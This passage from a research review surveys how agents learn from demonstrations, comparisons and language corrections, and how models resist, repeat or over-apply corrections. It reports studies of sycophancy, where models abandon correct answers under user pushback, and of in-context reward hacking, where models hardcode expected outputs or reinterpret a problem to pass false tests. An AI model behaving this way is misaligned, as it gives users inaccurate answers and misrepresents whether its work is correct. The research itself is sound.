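Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person used two systems, one taught with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person. But the participants judged that the robot did the task significantly better when taught partly through comparisons. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so their demonstrations were worse than the simulated person's.

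The robot taught only by demonstrations also tended to learn the task incorrectly, in several cases giving too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle was closer in a new setup, the robot didn't try to reach the goal.

Participants did not find the comparisons easier, however. The robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each one, or over 11 minutes for all 15, and some pairs were hard to judge. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that asks whether a person would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The answer would cut the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two apart. They therefore developed a way to choose the question $Q$ that maximizes

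$$I(\omega;q\mid Q,b)-c(Q).$$

Here $I$ is the information the robot expects to gain about the weights from the person's answer $q$, given its current beliefs $b$, and $c(Q)$ is the cost of asking. The expected gain is low if the person would have to guess. The robot stops asking when every question's cost exceeds its expected gain. In further studies, people found questions chosen for their expected information gain easier to answer than those chosen by the older method used in the robot study above.

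### When more feedback stops helping

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared demonstrations and comparisons with two other signals. One was a correction in the form of an improved path, without words, and the other was an emergency stop. If the person never makes mistakes, each signal shows that one path $\xi^+$ is at least as good as another path $\xi^-$:

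$$\omega\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

A comparison gives one such condition on the weights, while a demonstration gives many, because at every step the person's chosen action must be at least as good as every alternative.

In a small grid with two features, demonstrations narrowed down the possible weights the most at every amount of feedback from one to 20 pieces. Comparisons nearly caught up at 15 to 20, while corrections and emergency stops leveled off far behind. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity because they can rank two bad paths, whereas demonstrations only show that the best path beats the rest. This could matter if the best path is blocked and the robot has to choose between worse ones.

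The robot's choice of comparisons matters too. In a grid with lava, comparisons of randomly chosen paths did worse than emergency stops. In most pairs, both paths touched the same amount of lava, while people would stop the robot just before it entered lava.

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not identify the goal. If two features always vary together there, like the square and the plum on it, none of these four signals can show which one matters. Their algorithm therefore picks environments that differ in useful ways, then picks the feedback to collect in each. Across two types of grid, it needed an average of about five environments with demonstrations and nine with emergency stops. The rewards it learned worked almost perfectly in new environments, except that emergency stops left some errors in the lava grids.

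### Six types of feedback on one benchmark

The widest comparison is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). It covers ten simulated tasks, most of which involve making a robot walk, run or swim. For each task, a program generated 10,000 pieces of each of six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two short stretches of behavior
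- demonstrations by an expert program
- corrections, in which the expert redoes a stretch of behavior better
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of the six types of feedback, then trained an agent to maximize its predicted reward. The two types based on groups generally did best, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, did no better than the other types and sometimes worse. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the errors harmed descriptions less than ratings and comparisons. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type on one running task but helped little on a walking task.

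The success of descriptions in this study is weak evidence that feedback in natural language would work as well, because each "description" is a number calculated from the true reward. A person could not easily provide 10,000 of them. The study also counts each piece of feedback equally, although demonstrating 50 steps of a simulated robot running takes far more effort than rating them. The results therefore show how much an algorithm can learn from each type of data, but not which type is the best use of a person's time.

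Metz and colleagues also found that, on the humanoid walking task, reward models that matched the true reward poorly still produced nearly expert behavior in the agents trained on them. So a signal can produce the right behavior in one setting without identifying the goal.

### What carries over to in-context agents

Only the agents built by Co-Reyes and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues adapt while their weights stay fixed. Sumers and colleagues studied people. Bıyık, Larian, Metz and their colleagues all fit a reward function to the feedback, then compute or train behavior that scores well under it.

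Limits on what a signal can distinguish apply to any learner. A demonstration of a complex rule, for example, is as ambiguous to a robot as to a person. Words also seem unlikely to help an agent that does not represent the features those words refer to, just as they did not help people whose teachers could not see the features.

The numbers apply less well to in-context agents, because Bıyık and colleagues built the rule for interpreting a preference into their robot, while an in-context agent has to learn such a rule in meta-training. It may learn the rule badly, as the agent in the rooms did with yes-or-no verdicts, or it may do better than a general rule if it has learned which goals are common. An episode could fit ten or 20 comparisons but not 10,000, so the results for small numbers of comparisons are the most relevant. The most direct test would give one in-context agent words, scores,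 preferences and demonstrations from real people, but none of these studies does that.

The table combines these results with what earlier experiments showed about labels, praise and blame:

| Signal | What it reveals about the goal | What it leaves open | What it costs the principal | What the two sides must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language correction | The part of the goal it names, sometimes a whole rule | Anything the principal forgets to mention, and how widely the remark applies | A sentence, and some thought about what the agent has misunderstood | A language, and the features its words refer to |
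| Direction, such as "southwest" | Which way to change the last attempt | How far to go, and what to do there | A word or two | A point of view, and knowledge of where the last attempt ended |
| Score | How good an attempt was and, over several attempts, which changes help | Which part of the attempt earned the score | Consistent judgments of several attempts | A scale, and whether it is absolute or relative to past behavior |
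| Success-or-failure label | Whether an attempt achieved the goal | After a failure, whether the goal or the execution was wrong | One judgment per attempt | A standard of success |
| Praise or blame | Whether the principal approves of something the agent did | Which action it refers to, and whether to repeat that action or move on | A word or a click, at the right moment | What praise, blame and silence mean |
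| Preference | Which of two attempts is better | Why, by how much, and whether either is good enough | Watching two attempts and telling them apart | An understanding of which differences count |
| Demonstration | One good way to do the task, and that the alternatives are probably no better | Which features of the performance mattered | The ability to do the task, sometimes with awkward controls | Similar ways of acting, and whether the person is teaching or just doing the task |

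## How agents misread corrections given in words

A language correction can name exactly what the principal wants changed and still fail. The agent may repeat the answer or action that the correction was about. It may also accept a false correction, or apply a correction about one case to others. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, because an agent that learns to resist false corrections may also resist true ones.

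### Ignoring the correction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models improve under nearly ideal feedback. A model tries to solve a problem. If it fails, GPT-4.1 mini, which has the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explains the mistake. The model then tries again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its input. If a comment contains the final answer, a filter hides it. The nine tasks include competition math, graduate-level science questions, trivia and multiplying large numbers.

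The five models, among them Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. Jiang and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. The best models ended 15% to 25% below the ideal on competition math and 3% to 8% below it on the science questions. On four of the tasks, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort Claude 3.7's remaining failures by cause. In 62.8% to 100% of these cases, depending on the task, Claude failed despite clear and accurate feedback. Most of the other failures involved poor feedback.

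Some of these failures are hard to explain by the difficulty of the problems. On a question with four options, a model that avoided the options it had already tried would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored the comments, but the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models resist feedback and ruled out most of them. Models that were more confident in their first answer did not resist feedback more. Resistance did not depend on how well known the subject of a trivia question was, or on how many reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few especially hard questions cannot explain the resistance. Making the models' answers more random from round to round helped little. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those the model had already tried helped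 more, but the models still missed the target on every task.

Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance. A model can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. This seems to have happened in an invented form of arithmetic that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary numbers, where no model scored above 20% after ten rounds.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* avoids this problem by tracing the source of errors only on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the correct information at once. In one of its tests, a user states a math problem with some wrong numbers and then corrects them one at a time. In another, the user reveals the problem piece by piece. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the errors in these longer conversations to the model's own earlier responses. The final response usually resembled the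 one before it, about as often when the earlier reasoning was misleading as when it was sound. The researchers call this contextual inertia.

Their remedy is a training reward with two parts:

$$R=R_v+\alpha R_s$$

$R_v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ is the average probability per word (a geometric mean) that the original model would give the same response if it had seen all the correct information in one message. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of this second part, which pulls the model toward what it would have written without the misleading conversation. These are the scores on math problems with corrected numbers:

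| Model | Before training | Trained with $R_v$ alone | Trained with both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 62% | 64% |

Most of the gain comes from training on such conversations with a reward for correct answers. The second part adds at most two points here and lowers one model's score by a point, although it helped more on problems given in pieces.

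Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how an earlier answer in the input affects Qwen3.5-27B's use of corrections. Ni took multiple-choice questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a note in which another participant named the right answer. The model corrected 80% of its mistakes when its first answer was left out of the input, but only 23% when its earlier reasoning and answer were included. Including them also made the model less likely to abandon a right answer when the note named a wrong one, whether Ni presented the text as the model's own work or as someone else's. The effect therefore seems to depend on a worked answer being in the input, not on who wrote it.

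### How much user feedback helps

Despite these results, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that comments can still be worth giving. They had models revise flawed responses with and without feedback, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether each revision had fixed the problem. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws themselves, such as naming the wrong software library. The others came from real conversations in which users had complained.

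| Flaws and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback resolved 9 to 35 percentage points more issues, though other figures in the paper give 32 rather than 35. The figures for real complaints are less certain because human annotators often disagreed with the judge about whether a revision had fixed the problem, whereas they mostly agreed on inserted errors.

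The comparison is a good one because the model gets a second try in both conditions, and a second try can help even without feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models and found that much of their improvement over several turns came from trying again. A model's comments on its own work added little beyond that, while feedback from the strongest outside teachers added substantially more. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, more specific feedback helped more. Telling Qwen3 8B only that something was wrong raised its success by 10 points, pointing out the problem raised it by 17, and explaining the fix by 32.

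Feedback Friction and this study are compatible because Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much one comment helps, while Jiang and colleagues measured what remained unsolved after ten comments. The tasks also differ. Replacing the name of a software library is easy once someone has pointed it out, but a competition math problem can stay hard even after feedback.

The study also suggests why others have underestimated feedback. When only the revision made with feedback fixed a real user's problem, a judge model comparing the two revisions chose it in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which seem to have influenced the judge's choices.

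### Repeating the error

An agent that uses software tools receives many of its corrections as error messages. The program that runs the agent usually adds both the failed call and the error to the agent's input, so that the agent can avoid the mistake next time. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this works, using a quantity called corrective gain:

$$G(a)=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi\big(a\mid C\oplus(a,o)\big)$$

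Here $C$ is the input before the attempt, $a$ is the failed action, $o$ is the error message, and $\oplus$ means adding $a$ and $o$ to $C$. $G$ is positive if the record of the failure makes the agent less likely to repeat the action. If the probability of repeating it rises from 1% to 10%, $G$ is about −2.3.

Gumaan tested six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. The average corrective gain was negative for every model. On average, each token (a word or part of a word) of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidates (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When a model always chose its most likely next token, it never wrote the failed call before the attempt, but wrote it word for word in 19%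 of cases afterwards. Gumaan also tested three of the models on repairing faulty programs, with the same result.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that didn't indicate success or failure. The effect was still 83% as large, so most of the harm comes from having the text of the failed call in the input. Adding a hint about the right argument to the error message made no measurable difference, while quoting the failed call a second time made agents more likely to repeat it.

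Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Simply noting that the first attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability unchanged. Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself:

| What happens after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
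|---|---|---|
| The input shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| The input describes the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
| The program deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The input shows both, and the program blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt gives the model the same input that led to the failure, so a model that always picks its most likely output makes the same call again. Some randomness would reduce this problem. The instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance, but the model did solve more tasks with it, and Gumaan could not identify why.

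Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run, the model made the same faulty call five times while trying to save a file. When the program blocked exact repeats, the model kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, but it still hadn't worked out what was wrong.

The effect may be weaker or absent in large models. Within each model family, the larger model showed a smaller effect because it copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so the line is a poor basis for prediction. Larger models may also learn more from the error message, although Gumaan saw no sign of this in the range tested. The failed calls were made by altering correct ones, so they may differ from the mistakes a large model would make.

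Some of the tendency persists in larger models. Kwon and colleagues' Qwen model with 9 billion weights repeated old programs more often when it saw them, and Ni's model with 27 billion kept wrong answers that were in its input. The remedy also has a drawback: if a principal says "the second number is wrong," an agent that no longer sees what it wrote may not know which number they mean.

### Giving way to false corrections

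A model that changes its answer after a correction has not necessarily understood it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user when the evidence doesn't support them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured it separately from justified changes of mind. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. These are averages over four sets of questions:

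| Model | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given good evidence. All four models used the evidence less when it was presented as the user's opinion.

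Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training on both resisting pressure and accepting evidence reduced this conflict but did not remove it. The two behaviors depended on many of the same components in the models, which may explain why changing one so often changed the other.

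Larger and newer models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by replaying a conversation with and without one line of pushback and comparing how often the model changed its answer. On moral questions, the models that changed most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that changed most when a user only challenged the answer. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers rose by 38 points after an opinion and 5 after a mild challenge, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 13 and 22. Pushback also changed models' answers much more often on questions where their answers varied from one run to the next.

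When a model changes its answer to an arithmetic question after pushback, it can be correcting a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Of these recalculated replies, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing work, and after a confident opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would not distinguish Sonnet's self-correction from Haiku's tendency to give in to pushback.

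Other tests show that telling a model only that it is wrong can achieve little. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a chemistry model that was told its answers were wrong whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The loss of accuracy was largest after the training stage that used preferences.

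A user who insists on a wrong answer can make a model less accurate even when its input contains all the evidence it needs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), this insistence lowered the accuracy of two models by 12.6 and 32.9 points. In one group of 468 questions that the less affected model, gpt-oss, had previously answered correctly, it no longer gave the correct answer to 67. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and more often declined to answer.

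A false argument can do more damage than a false statement. In Ni's experiment, placing a persuasive false argument before the question raised the model's error rate from 1% to 67%. Putting the model's own correct solution in the input before the argument removed about half of this effect. The model's own solutions thus weakened false corrections as well as true ones, so removing them from the input helps only if the principal is more likely to be right than the agent.

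The wording of a reply may not reveal whether the model has changed its position. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a user doubts the model's correct statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model apologizes for its error and then repeats the same year. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often mix agreement and disagreement when they respond to a false claim, which makes the disagreement easy to miss.

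Most of these tests use questions whose answers do not depend on the user. Corrections about a goal are different, because the principal usually knows best what they want. If the principal says "no, the other cup," the agent should normally accept the correction, even if it was confident. But if the principal says "that cup is clean" and the agent can see a stain, it should check. A model that rarely changes its answers to factual questions will therefore not necessarily handle corrections about goals well, because it might have learned to resist both kinds of correction.

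### Applying a correction too widely

An agent can misjudge how far a true correction applies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The user might want one vegan meal for a guest or might never eat animal products. The correction fits both explanations equally well, so the agent must rely on what it already knows about the user, or ask.

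Much negative feedback may be valuable for the person who gave it but would make answers worse for others. In one study, Gemini 3 Flash judged that only 47.9% of the negative feedback it examined from real conversations contained something that should apply to every user with the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments.

An agent can apply a correction too broadly for as long as the correction stays in its input, as with the request to leave out emojis. An agent that saves corrections as rules for later tasks therefore needs to record when each one applies. For example, "Grasp the cup from the top" is good advice for an empty cup, but not for one full of hot tea.

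### Pursuing the evaluator's approval

Feedback can also draw an agent away from its task when the agent treats approval as the goal. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that doesn't serve the intended purpose. The term usually refers to training, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares it with similar failures that arise when a system selects among outputs or revises its prompts. Pan and others (2024) described in-context reward hacking, which occurs while an agent with fixed weights revises its work in response to feedback. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its work for another model's approval. The evaluator's score could keep rising while the true quality fell.

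*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to incorrect test results in programming problems. A model writes a program, sees one test that it fails, and revises the program. The researchers swapped the expected results of two tests for each problem, so that no correct program could pass them. Hidden tests then showed whether the program still solved the original problem.

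All six models got worse as they revised their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 steadily lost accuracy, although it had steadily improved when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy a false test, then often undid the change when a correct test failed. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the whole problem so that the false test looked right, and writing the expected result directly into the program was less common. Reinterpreting the problem is another case of applying a correction too broadly, since one failed test led the model to change its idea of the task.

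Most of the visible tests were correct and agreed with the description. This weakens the objection that the models had reason to trust the tests because a principal's examples may be closer to what they want than the description is. A careful agent could have pointed out the contradiction between the description and the remaining tests instead of silently changing the program's purpose.

### Training with a teacher who is always right

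An agent trained with a teacher that is always right has no incentive to learn when to disagree. Suppose the teacher's comment is right with probability $c$, and the agent correctly judges whether it is right with probability $q$. Assume the agent succeeds exactly when it follows a right comment or ignores a wrong one. An agent that follows every comment then succeeds with probability $c$, and an agent that relies on its own judgment of each comment succeeds with probability $q$.

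If the teacher is perfect during training ($c=1$), always giving way works every time, while an agent with $q=0.9$ would lose 10% of its rewards by checking. The outer loop would therefore reinforce giving way. If the agent later works for someone who is right only 70% of the time and still always gives way, it will succeed 70% of the time when it could have succeeded 90% of the time. The assistant in the grid had the same problem when lemons were always the target.

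The training method of Klissarov and colleagues has this weakness in one respect. A comment always means that the student was wrong, so the student gains nothing by questioning it.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this concern. They trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems with correct feedback, then tested it with some false tests. They also trained a version that saw false tests during practice, with a reward that still depended on solving the original problem. GPT-5 counted the revisions that showed reward hacking:

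| Version of Qwen3 8B | Revisions with reward hacking | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct feedback | 855 | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| Trained with some false feedback as well | 85 | 47.7% | 50.5% |

The original model made 229 such revisions, so training with correct feedback almost quadrupled the number. Another model, a version of Llama 8B, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It made 61 before training, 196 after training with correct feedback and 119 after training that included false feedback. Both models also went through a stage of ordinary single-attempt training, which may account for part of the rise.

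Practice with false feedback made the Qwen model more cautious about using feedback and slightly lowered its accuracy on a separate set of problems with correct tests. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks with some irrelevant descriptions, the networks learned to discount every description by the same amount. In both cases, training seems to have reduced the models' overall reliance on feedback more than it improved their ability to tell good feedback from bad.

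Some remedies for ignored corrections encourage agents to rely on corrections too much. *RoboThink* trained a robot controller to use its feedback by having it follow comments about a drift that was not there. This also rewarded the controller for trusting comments over its own observations.

When challenged on arithmetic, Sonnet 4.6 recalculated, which can correct a wrong answer and confirm a right one. This may be a better behavior to train for. A training program could mix true and false comments that the agent can check, and reward it only for a correct final answer. Tests should then measure separately how many wrong answers the agent corrects after true comments and how many right answers it keeps after false ones. When only the principal knows the goal, the agent can't check a correction by recalculating, so it would have to compare the correction with the principal's earlier signals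 or ask what the principal meant.

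## When a demonstration and the feedback disagree

An agent may sometimes watch someone do a task one way while its own score shows that this way is wrong. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that observed both a demonstrator and its own score. Shah and colleagues then tested the agent with a bad demonstrator, and it kept following the demonstrator while its own score fell.

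### How the agent learned to follow

The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape with hills, obstacles and several colored spheres. It earns points by entering the spheres in a repeating order that is hidden from it and changes from episode to episode. The first sphere it enters always earns +1. After that, it gets +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so a random order of five spheres has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

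In training, a scripted "expert" bot that knows the order walks the route. The agent gets no reward for following the bot, but it is also trained to predict the bot's position, because agents trained without this objective treated the bot as background. The agent's recurrent network receives the previous step's reward as input, so it has the information it needs to notice a mistake.

At each of the episode's 1,800 steps, the bot has a small chance of vanishing if it is visible, or of reappearing if it is hidden. In the final version of training, it switched about 2 to 40 times per episode on average. An agent that could only follow would struggle to earn anything while the bot was gone, so this dropout encourages the agent to remember the order.

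Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent learned from the expert with

$$CT=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the full episode, for none of it, or for the first half. The formula gives about 0 for an agent that doesn't use the expert, about 0.75 for one that only follows the expert, and about 1 for one that follows and then remembers.

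When the agent trained in a small, flat world with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, and then fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order without the expert, by trying spheres and checking the reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted to study imitation, so they designed later training to keep the agent from learning to do this. Whenever the measure was high, the training program made the worlds harder. Following the expert therefore still earned more reward than experimenting, and the final agent could not solve the task alone.

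The agent was still very good at following the expert. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the other direction would have earned just as much. It could also follow recordings of one member of the research team playing.

### The bad demonstrator

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, and switched off the dropout. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept getting penalties. Over 100 test runs, it did far worse than a random policy. Ideally, it would have noticed the first penalties and started exploring. The final agent may have lacked the skill to find the order by itself, but it could still have done better by stopping after the first sphere and keeping its +1.

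Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent still steered competently around obstacles, but in pursuit of its partner.

The anti-expert never left during this test, so the test doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already tried two other versions. In one episode, the bot showed a wrong order and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone. In another, the bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent switched too, although it had been earning rewards with the correct order. These are single episodes, but they suggest that a new demonstration could outweigh the agent's own past success.

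The agent coped much better with an expert that made random errors than with an anti-expert. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's movements, which had never happened in training, the agent could still find and remember the right order until the noise exceeded 30%. Random errors tend to cancel out as the expert repeats its route, but an anti-expert's errors do not, so watching an anti-expert for longer does not help.

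### How quickly an agent should lose trust

A simple calculation shows how an ideal Bayesian agent would use the penalties. Suppose a penalty has probability 0.01 after following a reliable partner to a sphere and 0.8 after following a bad one. Each penalty then divides the odds that the partner is reliable by 80:

| Initial probability that the partner is reliable | After one penalty | After two | After three |
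|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Following a reliable partner earns an average of 0.98 points per sphere, and following a bad one loses 0.6, so an agent should stop following once the probability that its partner is reliable falls below 0.38. An agent that starts with this probability at 0.99 should stop after two penalties in a row, and one that starts at 0.9999 should stop after three. An agent that starts at 1 will never stop, however many penalties it receives.

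An agent trained only with good experts has the same problem as one trained with a teacher who is always right. Suppose an agent visits 20 spheres per episode and quits after its second penalty. With a bad partner, it loses an average of 1.5 points instead of 12. With a reliable partner, it loses about 0.1 points because it occasionally quits after two accidental penalties. Quitting this early therefore raises its average score only if more than about 1% of partners are bad. If none are, training would slightly discourage the agent from checking its score. Bhoopchand and colleagues find their agent's failure unsurprising, since it had encountered only near-perfect experts.

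This is an idealization, and the network may not store anything like a probability that its partner is reliable. It may also have learned a different meaning for penalties in training. If the expert is always right, a penalty means that the agent has strayed from the route and should return to the expert. An agent with this habit would respond to penalties for following the anti-expert by following it more closely. Or the network may hardly use the reward input. One of its neurons was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever the reward, although other neurons could still have represented the reward. Researchers could test these explanations by changing only the reward input while the partner walks the same route.

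### Training with partners of mixed quality

Training with varied partners might fix the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose including noisy experts and experts with other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore. They repeat the suggestion in the journal version of their paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, but did not test it.

Shah and colleagues tested the general idea on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the coin's position varied during training, but only within the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

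That is encouraging, but a coin's position is easy to vary, and a partner can be bad in many more ways. It might start well and go wrong later, or skillfully pursue a goal that the agent doesn't share. Designers have to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety, which Shah and colleagues consider a core difficulty. Yet imitation learning in robotics typically assumes only one possible demonstrator, as *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) points out.

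Agents can learn to follow selectively if they can see how well a partner is doing. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an earlier, two-dimensional version of the sphere task, with a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong move. Partners turned from red to blue as they earned rewards and went back to red after a penalty. The trained agents waited while the expert found the order and took the penalties, then followed once it was safe. Most of these agents outscored their experts.

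With imperfect experts, the agents still did better than agents trained alone, but only one training run in five produced an agent that outscored its experts. The agents did not have to choose between good and bad partners present at the same time. Ndousse and colleagues leave to future work experts with different goals and partners whose success is not visible.

An agent that stops trusting its partner also needs another way to do the task. Ndousse and colleagues found that an agent that always trained with experts gradually lost its ability to explore alone. When they removed the expert from 75% of training episodes, the agent kept its ability to learn from experts and to explore alone. It also did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, because those agents never discovered the best strategy.

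*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2022) studies a setting closer to choosing between partners. An agent played a cooperative game with many others, and its training reward depended only on its payoff. It learned to copy neighbors who were doing well, and to balance copying with learning by itself. So reinforcement learning can produce selective copying when some neighbors are better to copy than others.

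### Learning whom to trust

Language models trained with one good and one bad adviser did not learn to use the advisers' track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a math or coding problem, two advisers' solutions, and the same advisers' answers to five earlier problems. One adviser was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

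The researchers then changed the situation in two ways. In one test, the adviser with the good record gave a wrong answer and the one with the bad record gave the right one. A model that relied on track records would do much worse in this test. In the other, both advisers were wrong:

| Model and task | Trained without advisers | One adviser right, as in training | Reliability swapped | Both advisers wrong |
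|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, math | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, math | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, coding | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the advisers' reliability made little difference, so the models must have mostly judged the current solutions and paid little attention to who wrote them. When both advisers were wrong, the models did worse than models trained without any advisers. In training, one of the two solutions was always right, so a model could succeed by picking the more convincing one and never had to reject both. Training on advice of mixed quality was therefore not enough to prepare the models for two wrong advisers, because they learned to depend on a regularity the designers had left in place, as the sphere agent did.

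Zhou, Song and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first sees only the advisers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each adviser is. It then receives this summary with the new problem and solutions. With this split and an extra reward for naming the reliable adviser, Qwen reached 100% on both tasks. When the researchers added the same reward without the split, accuracy fell, in one case from 75.7% to 55.4%. The model had learned to guess the reliable adviser from the current solutions instead of from the advisers' past answers.

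Larger models could use track records without special training. In a harder test, one adviser was correct and three gave subtly altered solutions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 87.8% of 90 general-knowledge questions correctly without the track records and 98.9% with the two-step method.

But an agent that relies on an adviser's record can be misled if the adviser builds up trust and then goes wrong. When the researchers swapped the advisers' reliability, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the two-step method dropped by more than 40 percentage points, which shows that it was using the record. The sphere agent failed in a similar way when its expert switched to a wrong order halfway through. An agent needs to keep updating its trust on new evidence, and a summary written before the current problem cannot include evidence from that problem.

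### When examples contradict an instruction

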